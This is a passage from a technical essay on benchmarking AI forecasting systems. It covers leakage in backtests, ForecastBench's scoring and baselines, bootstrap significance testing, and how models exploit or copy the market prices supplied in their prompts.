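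Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage either. The earlier questions may have been harder, for example, and leakage may have made up the difference. Zhang and Stadie prove that one model's scores are not enough to distinguish leakage from real changes in accuracy, however many questions it answers. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

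Even a small leak can improve a Brier score substantially. Suppose a model without leaked information would have given an event a 30% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.49. If a vague memory from training moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to 0.12. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its Brier score. Because the improvement is proportional to the original score, leaks help most on questions whose outcomes surprised people, and very little on easy ones.

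Testers can separate leakage from other causes of worse scores by adding a second baseline, a model from the same period or family whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. Suppose the newer model's Brier score is 0.05 worse on questions that resolved after its cutoff than on those that resolved before it, and the older model's score is 0.04 worse across the same two sets. The older model cannot have seen any of the answers, so its 0.04 reflects changes in the questions and aging knowledge. The remaining 0.01 is the estimate of leakage. This works only if the two models' knowledge ages in the same way, and a very weak older model makes the estimate too high. Testers without such a model can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because without leakage accuracy should decline gradually.

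Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on pairs of models in which they had planted leaks, and the methods found the leaks and flagged nothing on clean questions. On leading commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five other cases where the simple before-and-after comparison would have raised suspicion. Backtests can therefore be useful, but a tester has to show that a given one is free of leakage.

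### Frozen collections and audits

The most thorough defence against leakage through search is to save the web pages when the question is asked. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this for FutureSearch in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, using 1,417 questions that opened in October 2025 and resolved by December. They stored about 10,000 pages for each question, some 15 million in all, and removed questions whose outcomes someone could have known before they were asked. Agents search this collection instead of the live web, so a new system can search the same pages as an old one.

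The best single-model agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. A Brier score equals the score of the base-rate forecast, plus an error for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The agent's published breakdown gives 0.005 and 0.073 for the last two terms, so the base-rate forecast must score about 0.199. The agent's skill is 34% against that baseline and 48% against always forecasting 50%. The base-rate baseline is demanding because it uses the test outcomes. The average forecast of four agents, two running Claude Opus 4.6 and the others Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 0.125 on nearly the same questions, so it is the stronger baseline for more elaborate systems.

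Frozen pages do not fully prevent leakage. El Lahib and colleagues point out that the original version of FutureSearch's tool used live Google rankings to choose among the stored pages, so the order of results could reflect hindsight. The collection also becomes less useful as models are trained on more recent data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, so Liptay and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

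All the questions also come from the same few months, so a lucky system can look skilled. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin flip that gives every event in a test either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a log score of 0.69 (lower is better). One who always says two-thirds gets 0.64 if that is the true chance and 0.87 if it is not. The second forecaster does worse on average, but if some systems always say two-thirds and others always say one-third, one group will beat the 50% forecaster every time. The top system on a single period is therefore likely to be overconfident and lucky. Testing on several separate periods would reveal this.

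Tests that search the live web need other safeguards against leakage. Kevin Murphy's backtest used four: a date filter, a language model that then removed search results containing later information, data tools that returned no values from after the forecast date, and a block on the web pages that settle the questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a check on the model's written reasoning. The check splits the reasoning into separate claims, dates the evidence for each one, and has the model try again without any claim that depends on later information. Merely telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date left substantial leakage.

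Audits by a second model suggest that layered filters catch most leaks. The developers of the AIA Forecaster, another system that searches the web, reported a leak rate of 1.65%, close to the 1.5% in Murphy's audit. Both are far below the 33% of pages in El Lahib and colleagues' audit, but they are rates per search result, and a single leaked result can spoil a forecast. Liptay and colleagues' agents typically looked at 50 to 300 search snippets per question. If 1.5% of results leak independently, an agent that sees 50 of them has about a 53% chance of meeting at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the share of questions affected is likely to be lower, and many flagged results will not reveal the answer. Testers could settle the matter by reporting that share and the system's score without the affected questions.

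## ForecastBench's data questions and a baseline without a language model

Live tests avoid most of the leakage that affects backtests. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, is a live test that any developer can enter. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *ForecastBench*. Every two weeks, the organizers' software draws a new set of questions and releases it to developers 24 hours before the forecasts are due. Each night, the software checks which questions have resolved and updates a public leaderboard.

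Half of ForecastBench's questions, called market questions, come from the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the Rand Forecasting Initiative, and each has a crowd forecast. Software generates the other half, called data questions, by filling in templates with data from five sources. ACLED counts protests, battles and other conflict events, FRED publishes US economic indicators, and Yahoo Finance has share prices. DBnomics supplies daily temperatures at French weather stations, and Wikipedia has tables of chess ratings, swimming records and vaccines. A typical data question is whether a share's closing price will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecasts are due.

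A data question needs up to eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead, while a market question needs one. The ten-year forecasts from 2024 will not resolve until 2034. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out that the questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons and toward data questions.

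The overall score gives the two halves equal weight. The software averages the Brier scores within each half, averages the two results, and converts that average to the Brier Index, where higher is better. In April 2026, one leading entry had 1,421 resolved data forecasts and 200 resolved market forecasts, so each market outcome counted about seven times as much as each data outcome.

Entries from different rounds answer different questions, and some rounds are easier than others. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain, the leaderboard therefore adjusts each score:

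Adjusted Brier score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

For data questions, ForecastBench estimates each question's difficulty with a statistical model that treats every score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. If a question's difficulty is 0.30 and the average difficulty is 0.18, a system that scored 0.26 on it gets an adjusted score of 0.26 − (0.30 − 0.18) = 0.14.

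### The trivial forecasters

The organizers score some trivial forecasters alongside the real entries. One always forecasts 50% and scores 50. Another, the Imputed Forecaster, uses the answers that the software fills in when an entry leaves a question blank, which are the market price on the due date for market questions and 50% for data questions. Based on figures in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the due-date price alone scored about 76 on the market half in April 2026, so the Imputed Forecaster would have scored about 61 overall. The best AI entry scored 67.9 and fifth place on the leaderboard scored 67.2, so neither trivial forecaster was near the top.

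The Imputed Forecaster is strong on market questions but uninformed on data questions, where it always forecasts 50%. That forecast is even weaker on combination questions, which made up half of each set in the original design. Forecasters gave a probability for each of the four ways two questions could resolve: both "yes", both "no", or one of each in either order. Exactly one of the four comes true, so the base rate is 25%. Always forecasting 25% gives a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

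### Base rates for data questions

The base rate for a data question is the share of earlier questions from the same source and template that resolved "yes". Kevin Murphy published these rates with his backtest on ForecastBench questions. The last column below shows the Brier score that the base-rate forecast would get if later questions resolved "yes" at exactly that rate.

| Source and question | Base rate | Brier score if the rate holds |
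|---|---|---|
| ACLED: more than ten times the usual number of events | 0% | 0.00 |
| ACLED: any increase in events | 23% | 0.18 |
| Wikipedia: a vaccine for a given disease will exist | 0% | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia: a chess rating will rise by at least 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia: a chess ranking will be as high or higher | 68% | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia: a swimmer will still hold a world record | 99% | 0.01 |
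| FRED: an economic indicator will be higher | 42% | 0.24 |
| Yahoo Finance: a share price will be higher | 58% | 0.24 |
| DBnomics: a temperature will be higher | 56% | 0.25 |

On questions about vaccines, records and conflict spikes, a forecast of no change is nearly always right because the quantity rarely changes within a few months. A language model that gives a 1% chance of a new sepsis vaccine by next month and a simple rule that always predicts no change both get nearly perfect scores.

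In the last three rows, the base rate is hardly better than 50%. The answer to "Will the value be higher than today?" depends on where today's value falls in the range of values likely on the later date. A share price behaves much like a random walk, so today's value is close to the middle of that range and a forecaster can hardly improve on 50%. Some economic indicators have trends that a forecaster can extend. For example, the US six-month Treasury bill rate fell from about 5.25% to 3.5% between 2024 and 2026. Murphy judged that, of the 36 FRED series in his sample, roughly eight had strong trends and 18 were effectively random walks. Temperatures follow the seasons, which a single base rate for the whole year ignores.

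A single rate also ignores the horizon. If the risk of a swimmer's record being broken is constant, a 99% chance that the swimmer still holds it after 90 days becomes roughly 66% after ten years. Ignoring the horizon did little harm in Murphy's test, since none of his data questions ran longer than 90 days, but the same base rates would be badly wrong on ForecastBench's longest questions.

### A temperature question, step by step

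One of the questions due on 26 October 2025 was whether the daily average temperature at Mont-de-Marsan, in south-west France, would be higher on certain later dates than on the due date. The question came with a ten-day-old reading of 14.4°C, but the later temperatures had to exceed the 26 October value, which was 11.7°C.

Murphy's seasonal rule looks up every earlier reading taken within ten days of the target's place in the calendar. Fourteen years of records, with some gaps, give about 270 readings. The rule then counts how many were above 11.7°C:

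Probability = (readings above today's value + 1) ÷ (all readings + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the probability from reaching 0% or 100%. The dates and outcomes below are real, but the counts are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Date | Earlier readings above 11.7°C | Seasonal forecast | Outcome | Seasonal rule's squared error | Squared error of the 56% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 135 of 270 | 50% | yes | 0.25 | 0.19 |
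| 25 November | 54 of 270 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 24 January | 30 of 270 | 11% | no | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Average | | | | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25 on these three dates, and the naive forecast that the temperature will not be higher would score 0.33. A forecaster who used the ten-day-old reading of 14.4°C would have counted fewer warm days and given too low a probability for 2 November.

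Across all 40 temperature questions in his sample, Murphy's seasonal rule had a Brier Index of 59.1. Cassi, the company behind the top AI entry on the leaderboard at the time, scored 51.0, about the same as always saying 50%. Murphy also gave the temperature series directly to a language model, which did worse than the seasonal rule.

### Murphy's baseline and his system

Murphy built a baseline without a language model by combining the strongest simple rule for each half of ForecastBench. The baseline gives the market price shown with the question on market questions, and the base rate for the source and question type on data questions.

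His own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for up to ten steps per question. The model receives the baseline's forecast as a starting point. At each step it can search the web, open a page or fetch a data series, and it rewrites a short summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The final forecast combines five separate runs.

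The system is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but the model doesn't calculate anything with it. Murphy tested several versions that did, on 80 questions with the same evidence. The best of them scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for BLF.

The main test used 100 market and 100 data questions from each of two rounds, due on 26 October and 9 November 2025, for a total of 400 question-date instances. Some questions appeared in both rounds, so 355 were distinct. Most data questions had resolved at three horizons, which brought the total to 791 outcomes.

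Murphy compared BLF and the baseline with three entries from the April 2026 leaderboard. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two of them in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. For one, xAI gave its Grok 4.20 model web search and a programming tool and averaged eight forecasts. For the other, Cassi had several models forecast from retrieved news, then had a model review any forecast that was far from the market price. The third entry, Foresight-32B from Lightning Rod Labs, is a smaller model trained on the outcomes of past questions. Grok had entered only the October round and Foresight only the November round.

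| Forecaster | Overall | Market | Data | Overall lead over the baseline on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 73.3 | 83.8 | 62.7 | +3.4 (significant) |
| Cassi | 70.8 | 82.0 | 59.6 | about +0.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (October only) | 70.5 | 79.5 | 61.4 | +1.4 |
| Baseline | 69.9 | 81.5 | 58.3 | – |
| Foresight-32B (November only) | 69.3 | 81.0 | 57.6 | −1.5 |

BLF was the only system that beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. Its 3.4-point lead is large for this benchmark. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that the best language models gained 2.4 points in the year to October 2025. On data questions, BLF's Brier score was 0.139 and the baseline's was 0.174, which gives BLF a skill of 20% against the baseline and 44% against always forecasting 50%.

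If the baseline had used 50% on data questions and the same market prices, as ForecastBench's own trivial forecaster does, it would have scored about 65.8 overall. All four systems would have beaten it, BLF by about 7.5 points and Foresight by about 3.5.

The baseline finished about one point behind Cassi in Murphy's test, and Cassi scored 67.9 on the public leaderboard in April 2026. This suggests that the baseline, which uses no language model, would have scored about 67 there, close to the fifth-place score of 67.2.

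Murphy averages the Brier Indexes of the two halves, while ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first. With ForecastBench's method, BLF would have scored about 71.3 and the baseline 67.8, so the gap hardly changes.

### Paired comparison and the bootstrap

The choice of method accounted for less than 3% of the variance in Murphy's scores, while question difficulty accounted for 62%. The rest came from differences between runs and from methods that suited some questions better than others.

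A paired comparison removes the effect of difficulty by scoring both systems on the same questions. Suppose one system has squared errors of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 on three questions and another has 0.03, 0.28 and 0.68. The first system is better on every question, by 0.02 to 0.04. That is much stronger evidence than the averages alone, 0.30 and 0.33, which differ little compared with the range of the errors, from 0.01 to 0.68.

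If two systems answer separate sets of n questions, and each score has variance σ², the difference between their averages has variance 2σ²/n. If they answer the same questions and difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance, that share cancels, leaving 2σ²(1 − 0.62)/n. A paired test therefore needs about 38% as many questions for the same precision.

Grok and Foresight show how much a system's margin can change when it is compared with the baseline on the same questions. The baseline scored 69.0 on the October questions and 70.8 on the November ones, for an overall score of 69.9. Against that overall score, Grok would be 0.6 ahead and Foresight 0.6 behind. On the questions each one answered, Grok was 1.4 ahead and Foresight 1.5 behind.

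Even a paired difference can arise by chance, and the bootstrap estimates how likely that is. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the resolved outcomes, with replacement, so some outcomes appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates both systems' scores and records the difference. Murphy did this 5,000 times, sampling market and data outcomes separately. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the system trailed the baseline in 60 of the 5,000 samples, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × 60 ÷ 5,000 = 0.024. The bootstrap suits the Brier Index because the index includes a square root, so there is no simple textbook formula for its error.

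Grok's overall lead over the baseline was not significant, but Grok had only half as many outcomes as BLF. On data questions, Grok beat the baseline by 4.7 points, which was significant. On the October questions alone, BLF led the baseline by 2.8 points overall, which was not significant.

### How much weight the result can bear

The p-value for BLF's overall lead was below 0.01, so it would remain below 0.05 after a correction for the four systems that Murphy tested against the baseline. But the bootstrap treated the 791 outcomes as independent, even though one question's outcomes at 7, 30 and 90 days are related. Temperatures at the French weather stations also had an average correlation of 0.93, so 20 temperature questions from one round carry little more information than one. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

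Both rounds also came from the same autumn, two weeks apart. By Murphy's count, only 33% of the share-price questions resolved "yes", compared with a base rate of 58%. At that frequency, a 58% forecast has a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. BLF scored 49.6 on these questions, so it had no skill there either. Murphy later ran his system on all 23,150 resolved outcomes from 14 rounds. It scored about 69, compared with about 72 on the two test rounds, mainly because the test rounds had easier market questions. He expects the same effect on other systems, but he gives no baseline score for the 14 rounds.

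The test was a backtest, so leaked information from after the forecast date could have helped BLF but not a market price recorded before that date. A second model flagged such information in the search results for 14 (18%) of the 76 October questions on which BLF searched the web. Murphy did not measure how much this changed the forecasts. Leakage is less of a concern for the data questions that depend on a series, because his data tools returned only values up to the forecast date, although agencies may have revised some of those values since.

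Murphy writes that the base rates use only data from before each question, but his table of rates is labelled as computed from all ForecastBench questions. If the rates included test outcomes, the baseline was slightly harder to beat than one a forecaster could have used at the time.

Murphy designed the system, chose the rounds and ran the comparison himself, which gave him many chances to favor BLF without intending to. For example, he picked the seasonal rule after comparing several models on the same temperature questions used in the main test. He also adjusted BLF's probabilities with a formula fitted to the test data but did not adjust the baseline's. Phan and colleagues likewise adjusted their bot's probabilities but not the crowd's. In Murphy's case the adjustment mattered little, because without it BLF scored about 73.2 and still led the baseline by more than three points.

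The belief summary mattered more. Without it, the same agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.2, about level with the baseline, even though it could search the web and had the baseline's forecast in its prompt. The summary added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, but it made no clear difference for GPT-5.4, which scored 70.8 with it, about one point above the baseline. The baseline costs nothing to run, while one full evaluation of BLF cost about $250.

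All of these systems date from April 2026 or earlier, and Murphy presents his results as a snapshot. Developers have since released stronger models, which might beat the baseline by more.

### A harder baseline for the data half

BLF's language model did worse than the seasonal rule on the temperature questions, so Murphy had the system submit the rule's estimate instead. As a result, a fifth of BLF's data forecasts came from counting past temperatures. Some of its lead over the baseline is therefore not evidence about language models.

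We can estimate that share by giving the baseline the same rule. With a base rate of 56%, the baseline probably scored about 50 on the temperature questions. Replacing that score with the seasonal rule's 59.1 would raise the baseline's data score from 58.3 to about 60.3 and its overall score from 69.9 to about 70.9. BLF's lead would shrink from 3.4 points to about 2.4, and Cassi's would disappear.

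A similar rule is possible for the economic indicators. Murphy fits a straight line to the latest 30 observations, converts it into a probability that the value will rise, and moves that probability halfway to 50% because trends often end, so 90% becomes 70%. He then averages the result with how often the value was above today's level at the same time of year in the previous five years. For share prices, he moves the line's probability nine-tenths of the way to 50%, so 90% becomes 54%. BLF received these estimates through its data tools, but the baseline had only the fixed rates of 42% and 58%.

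An ordinary weather forecast is a much better baseline for temperatures a week ahead than a base rate or a seasonal rule. Murphy says short-term weather forecasts are the most likely way to improve his own system on these questions.

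## ForecastBench's market questions and the price the models are shown

ForecastBench's market questions come with a strong baseline, whereas testers have to construct one for the data questions. The baseline is the probability that people on the platforms supplying the market questions have already assigned to each question. The organizers include it in the material they send to forecasters, so a system can score well on these questions by repeating the probability in its prompt.

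### Two prices, ten days apart

ForecastBench's software draws each question set ten days before the forecasts are due. Karger and colleagues explain that this leaves time to survey human forecasters. When it draws the set, the software also records each question's current price, or crowd forecast, from its platform. Developers receive this "shown price" with the questions 24 hours before the deadline, when it is nine days old.

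ForecastBench calculates a market question's difficulty from a more recent price than the one the models are shown. Bastani and colleagues state that the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. The published scoring code, which the forum author Dominus examined in August 2026, uses the price on the day the forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions for which both prices are known, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767 (lower is better). The due-date price reflects ten more days of news and had about 9% less error.

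The Forecasting Research Institute defended this choice when Dominus asked about it. Entrants on the main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, may use search and other tools, so the Institute considers the due-date price the right reference for them. A separate baseline leaderboard is for models that are given neither tools nor the market price. For that leaderboard, the software estimates difficulty statistically, as it does for data questions.

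Two of the launch rules favored the market price. The organizers filled in blank forecasts with the due-date price so that nobody could gain an advantage by scraping the platforms' websites, but as a result, leaving a question blank scored better on average than copying the shown price. The software also scored unresolved questions against the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome. If a system copied a shown price of 40% and the price later moved to 45%, its squared error was only 0.0025. Against the real outcome, a 40% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24 even when the true probability is 40%. Dominus avoided both problems by counting only resolved questions and excluding filled-in forecasts.

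### The price-copying score

For market questions, the difficulty-adjusted score is

Adjusted Brier score = average of [(forecast − outcome)² − (due-date price − outcome)²] + average difficulty

The average difficulty is the due-date price's Brier score over all market questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The software then converts the result to the Brier Index. The invented example below has three questions, with squared errors in brackets.

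| Outcome | Due-date price | Shown price | Another forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 70% (0.09) | 60% (0.16) | 80% (0.04) |
| no | 30% (0.09) | 20% (0.04) | 20% (0.04) |
| no | 5% (0.0025) | 10% (0.01) | 5% (0.0025) |
| Average gap to the due-date price | 0 | +0.009 | −0.033 |
| Brier Index | 72.3 | 70.7 | 79.1 |

A forecaster who submits the due-date price has a gap of zero on every question, whatever the outcomes, and therefore an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.26. The shown price has an average gap of 0.0076 on the real questions, so a forecaster who submits it unchanged scores 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93. This price-copying score assumes that the forecaster answers a representative sample of the questions.

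| Forecast | Gap to the due-date price | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, the top AI entry | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Shown price | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |

The Institute based difficulty entirely on the market's error. According to Dominus, it reasoned that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. The Institute also tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. But the leaderboard does not show the score for copying the market price, 70.93, so a reader who sees a 68 may instead compare it with the 50 that comes from always saying 50%.

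The superforecasters' row is based on 57 resolved questions from a single round in July 2024. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on those questions, and the due-date price scored 0.1003. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports a much worse market score, 0.131, on 56 questions from the same round. A difference of one question can't explain that gap, so 0.131 is presumably the score of the older price that the models are shown. The superforecasters' skill was 34% relative to that price and 17% relative to the due-date price. They worked on the questions for nine days, so about half of their apparent advantage over the shown price may come from newer information.

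### 442 of 527 entries

Dominus's analysis covers 423,396 resolved market forecasts. It tests the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, excluding the organizers' trivial forecasters. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of its questions and recalculated the average gap to the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, 85 were not significantly different, and none was significantly better.

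The Institute's documents confirm the ten-day delay, the use of the market's Brier score as difficulty, and the formula for the index. Adding the average difficulty to the superforecasters' gap gives 75.6, which matches the published score. Dominus also recovered the average difficulty from the published scores and got 0.0768, close to the 0.0769 in the Institute's daily files. The post says in one place that the software fills missing forecasts with 50%, but under the launch rules this applies only to data questions. This cannot have affected the test because Dominus excluded filled-in forecasts.

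A more serious problem is how Dominus describes the result. Dominus writes that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses the adjusted score, in which zero means a tie with the due-date price. An entry with an average gap of +0.004 would have improved on the shown price and could still count as losing. Many of the entries probably never saw a price, since Vaticinus Research used the same public files and reports that the files include runs without one. The figure of 442 is sound as a comparison with the due-date price, but it overstates how many systems did worse than a price they were shown.

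On the tournament leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than 70.93, the score for copying the shown price, and 239 (88%) scored no higher than 72.26, the score for the due-date price. Some of the 69 entries that scored above 70.93 may have done so by luck.

Two earlier comparisons gave similar results, with no model beating the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best language model overall in ForecastBench's launch paper scored 0.109 on market questions, while the price in its prompt scored 0.096 (lower is better). The model that did best on market questions alone also scored 0.096. Vaticinus Research compared the price with 130 combinations of model and prompt on the July 2024 round, and the price beat them all. It scored 0.069, and the best combination, which used GPT-4o, scored 0.100. GPT-4o's score was 60% lower than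 always forecasting 50% would earn, but 45% higher than the price's, even though the price was in its prompt. Fourteen of the top 15 combinations had received the price.

### Why testing 527 entries needs a correction

A forecaster that is no better than the market can pass a bootstrap test by luck. Dominus called a result significant if the middle 95% of the bootstrap results lay entirely on one side of zero. Under that rule, an entry exactly as good as the market would appear better about 2.5% of the time. If all 527 entries were exactly that good, about 13 would appear better by chance.

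Before any correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market. Of the other 90, which might be as good as the market, about two should look significantly better by luck. Two did, Cassi and the superforecasters' median. Cassi's p-value was 0.004, meaning it failed to beat the due-date price in 0.4% of the bootstrap samples, and the superforecasters' p-value was 0.017.

Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. The limit is 5% × 1/527, or about 0.0001, for the first p-value, 5% × 2/527 for the second, and so on. The method accepts every result up to the last p-value that is within its limit. A p-value of 0.004 would therefore be within its limit only if about 43 entries had p-values at least that low.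 Only Cassi did, so the method accepts none.

In the other direction, the correction raised the count from 437 to 442. Because there are so many clear losers, the limit at the 442nd place is 4.2%, looser than the uncorrected test's 2.5%. Up to about 22 of the 442 could be false positives, which hardly changes the result.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) drew attention to Cassi because it had just overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute therefore picked the highest scorer from a long list, using mostly the same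 outcomes that Dominus tested a few weeks later. A test limited to questions that resolved after the July announcement would avoid this problem.

The correction also does not show that Cassi has no skill. Cassi's average gap to the due-date price was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, and its lead over the shown price would be larger, about 0.030. Dominus didn't test whether that lead would remain after the correction. Related questions from the same few months also make the intervals too narrow, as they did in Murphy's comparison. Cassi probably adds something to the shown price, but the evidence that it beats the due-date price is much weaker.

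### The same models with and without the price

The Institute runs some models twice on identical questions, once with the shown price in the prompt and once without it. These models have no search tools. Question difficulty is the same in both runs, so comparing them measures the effect of including the price.

Across 2,916 matched pairs in 30 runs, the median score was 51.5 without the price, little better than always forecasting 50%. With the price it was 68.1, still almost three points below the score for copying the price. The improvement was positive in 29 of the 30 runs, with a median of 15.7 points. In Brier scores, seeing the price reduced the models' error from about 0.235 to 0.102, but submitting the price unchanged would have reduced it to 0.085. The typical model moved its forecasts a long way toward the price, but was less accurate because it still departed from it.

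The launch results show the same effect in a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an overall Brier score of 0.122 with the shown values in its prompt and 0.136 without them. Its score on data questions was 0.138 in both cases, so the whole difference came from market questions, where it scored 0.107 with the price and 0.133 without it. Both market scores were worse than the 0.089 scored by the median of about 500 members of the public.

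Vaticinus Research compared 46 matched pairs from that round, covering 17 models. All 17 models' forecasts were closer to the price and more accurate when the prompt included it. The typical improvement in the Brier score was 0.033, much smaller than in Dominus's later comparison.

Some of the improvement comes from news, because a model without search has no information about events after its training, and the price reflects what traders have learned since then. A model that can search would probably gain less from seeing the price. None of the outside entries on the leaderboard has a matched run without the price, so nobody can calculate how much it helped Cassi.

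Showing models the market price can also hide progress, because models that stay near the same price get similar scores even if one would forecast much better without it. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best models were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year on market questions with the price, and by 0.036 a year without it.

### GPT-4.5's forecasts and the price

The Institute investigated copying because GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions in October 2025, although newer models had joined since its release that February. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it was shown, where 1 means that the two move together perfectly. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. They concluded that several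 models, including GPT-4.5, were simply copying the prices, and that the copying revealed little about the models' underlying ability.

They also noted that copying the shown price is a poor strategy, since a model could look up the current one. More capable models may do this without being told to. Dominus calls the due-date price's score of 72.26 unreachable by copying, but a system with web access could get close to it by fetching prices just before the deadline. Good Judgment wrote in April 2026 that it would be surprised if other entrants had not discovered this.

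Dominus looked for similar behavior in other entries. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. Several anonymous entries among the top 30 were within half a percentage point of the price on 41% to 67% of their questions.

A system's forecast may closely match the market price for several reasons. The system may have copied the price it was shown or fetched a newer one. It may have reached the same probability from the same news, which is often easy because half of these questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. For example, any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on whether a human will walk on Mars by 2030. The system may also have considered the price and kept it because it found no reason to change it, as a good forecaster often should. The superforecasters saw the same prices, and one wrote,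 "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Correlation with the price also doesn't measure accuracy. A forecaster who always added five points to the price would have a correlation of 1 but would usually score worse than one who copied it. A system that stays near the price on most questions can still beat it by departing from it on the few where the market is wrong. Reliably scoring better than the due-date price is therefore better evidence of an independent contribution than a low correlation.

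The matched runs are stronger evidence of how the models behave because their prompts differed only in the price. They show that the price changed the forecasts of the Institute's own models, but not whether those models copied the price or sensibly used it as evidence. A tester could find out by raising or lowering the price shown on a random sample of questions. A model that copies would follow the false price even when the news pointed the other way, but a model that weighs the evidence should not.

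In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), Good Judgment complains that the Institute's announcement about Cassi did not mention the copying problem, and that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently. Cassi's method uses the price to decide which forecasts to review. This makes the price the natural baseline for Cassi's score, though it doesn't make the score illegitimate.

### The price-copying score changes over time

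The average difficulty rises when the market does badly on newly resolved questions, and this changes every published score. Between April and August 2026, the average difficulty rose by 37%. Over the same period, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made no new forecasts and their gap to the market stayed at −0.0173. The due-date price's score fell from 76.3 to 72.3.

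Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable. In April, the best AI entry scored 75.8 on market questions. That is higher than the superforecasters' 75.6 in August, but about half a point lower than the April score of the due-date price, which the AI could have looked up. If the price shown in the prompt trailed the due-date price by as much in April as it did later, copying the shown price would have scored about 74.8, roughly one point less than the best AI entry.

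The mix of questions also affects the adjusted score. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters get better adjusted scores on questions where the market does worse. An entry that happened to answer many uncertain questions would gain from this. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited and found that correcting for it moved their gap only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favor.

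### Whatever is in the prompt becomes the baseline

When the prompt includes a strong forecast, a system should get credit only for improving on it. Beating a 50% forecast is then uninformative, because a program can do so by copying the supplied number without reading the question.

The same reasoning applies to Murphy's system, whose prompt included the baseline's forecast, and to the 2024 experiment in which Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median. In both cases, comparing the models with a constant forecast of 50% would have credited them with accuracy that came from the forecasts they were shown.

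The same rule applies to forecasts that a system can find with search tools. The fair baseline for a ForecastBench entry with no tools is the price it is shown, which scored 70.93 in August 2026, while an entry that can search the web until the deadline should be compared with a current price, which scored close to 72.26. A system with search can still find the price after it is removed from the prompt, because prediction markets are public and news articles quote them. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest markets' websites, which removes the most direct way to find it.

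The Institute already scores the due-date price as one of its trivial forecasters, and Dominus recommends that it also mark the price-copying score on the leaderboard. The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. If it does, readers will lose the only ranking in which models forecast market questions without seeing the price, which would make it more important to display the price-copying score.

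## The claim of parity with superforecasters

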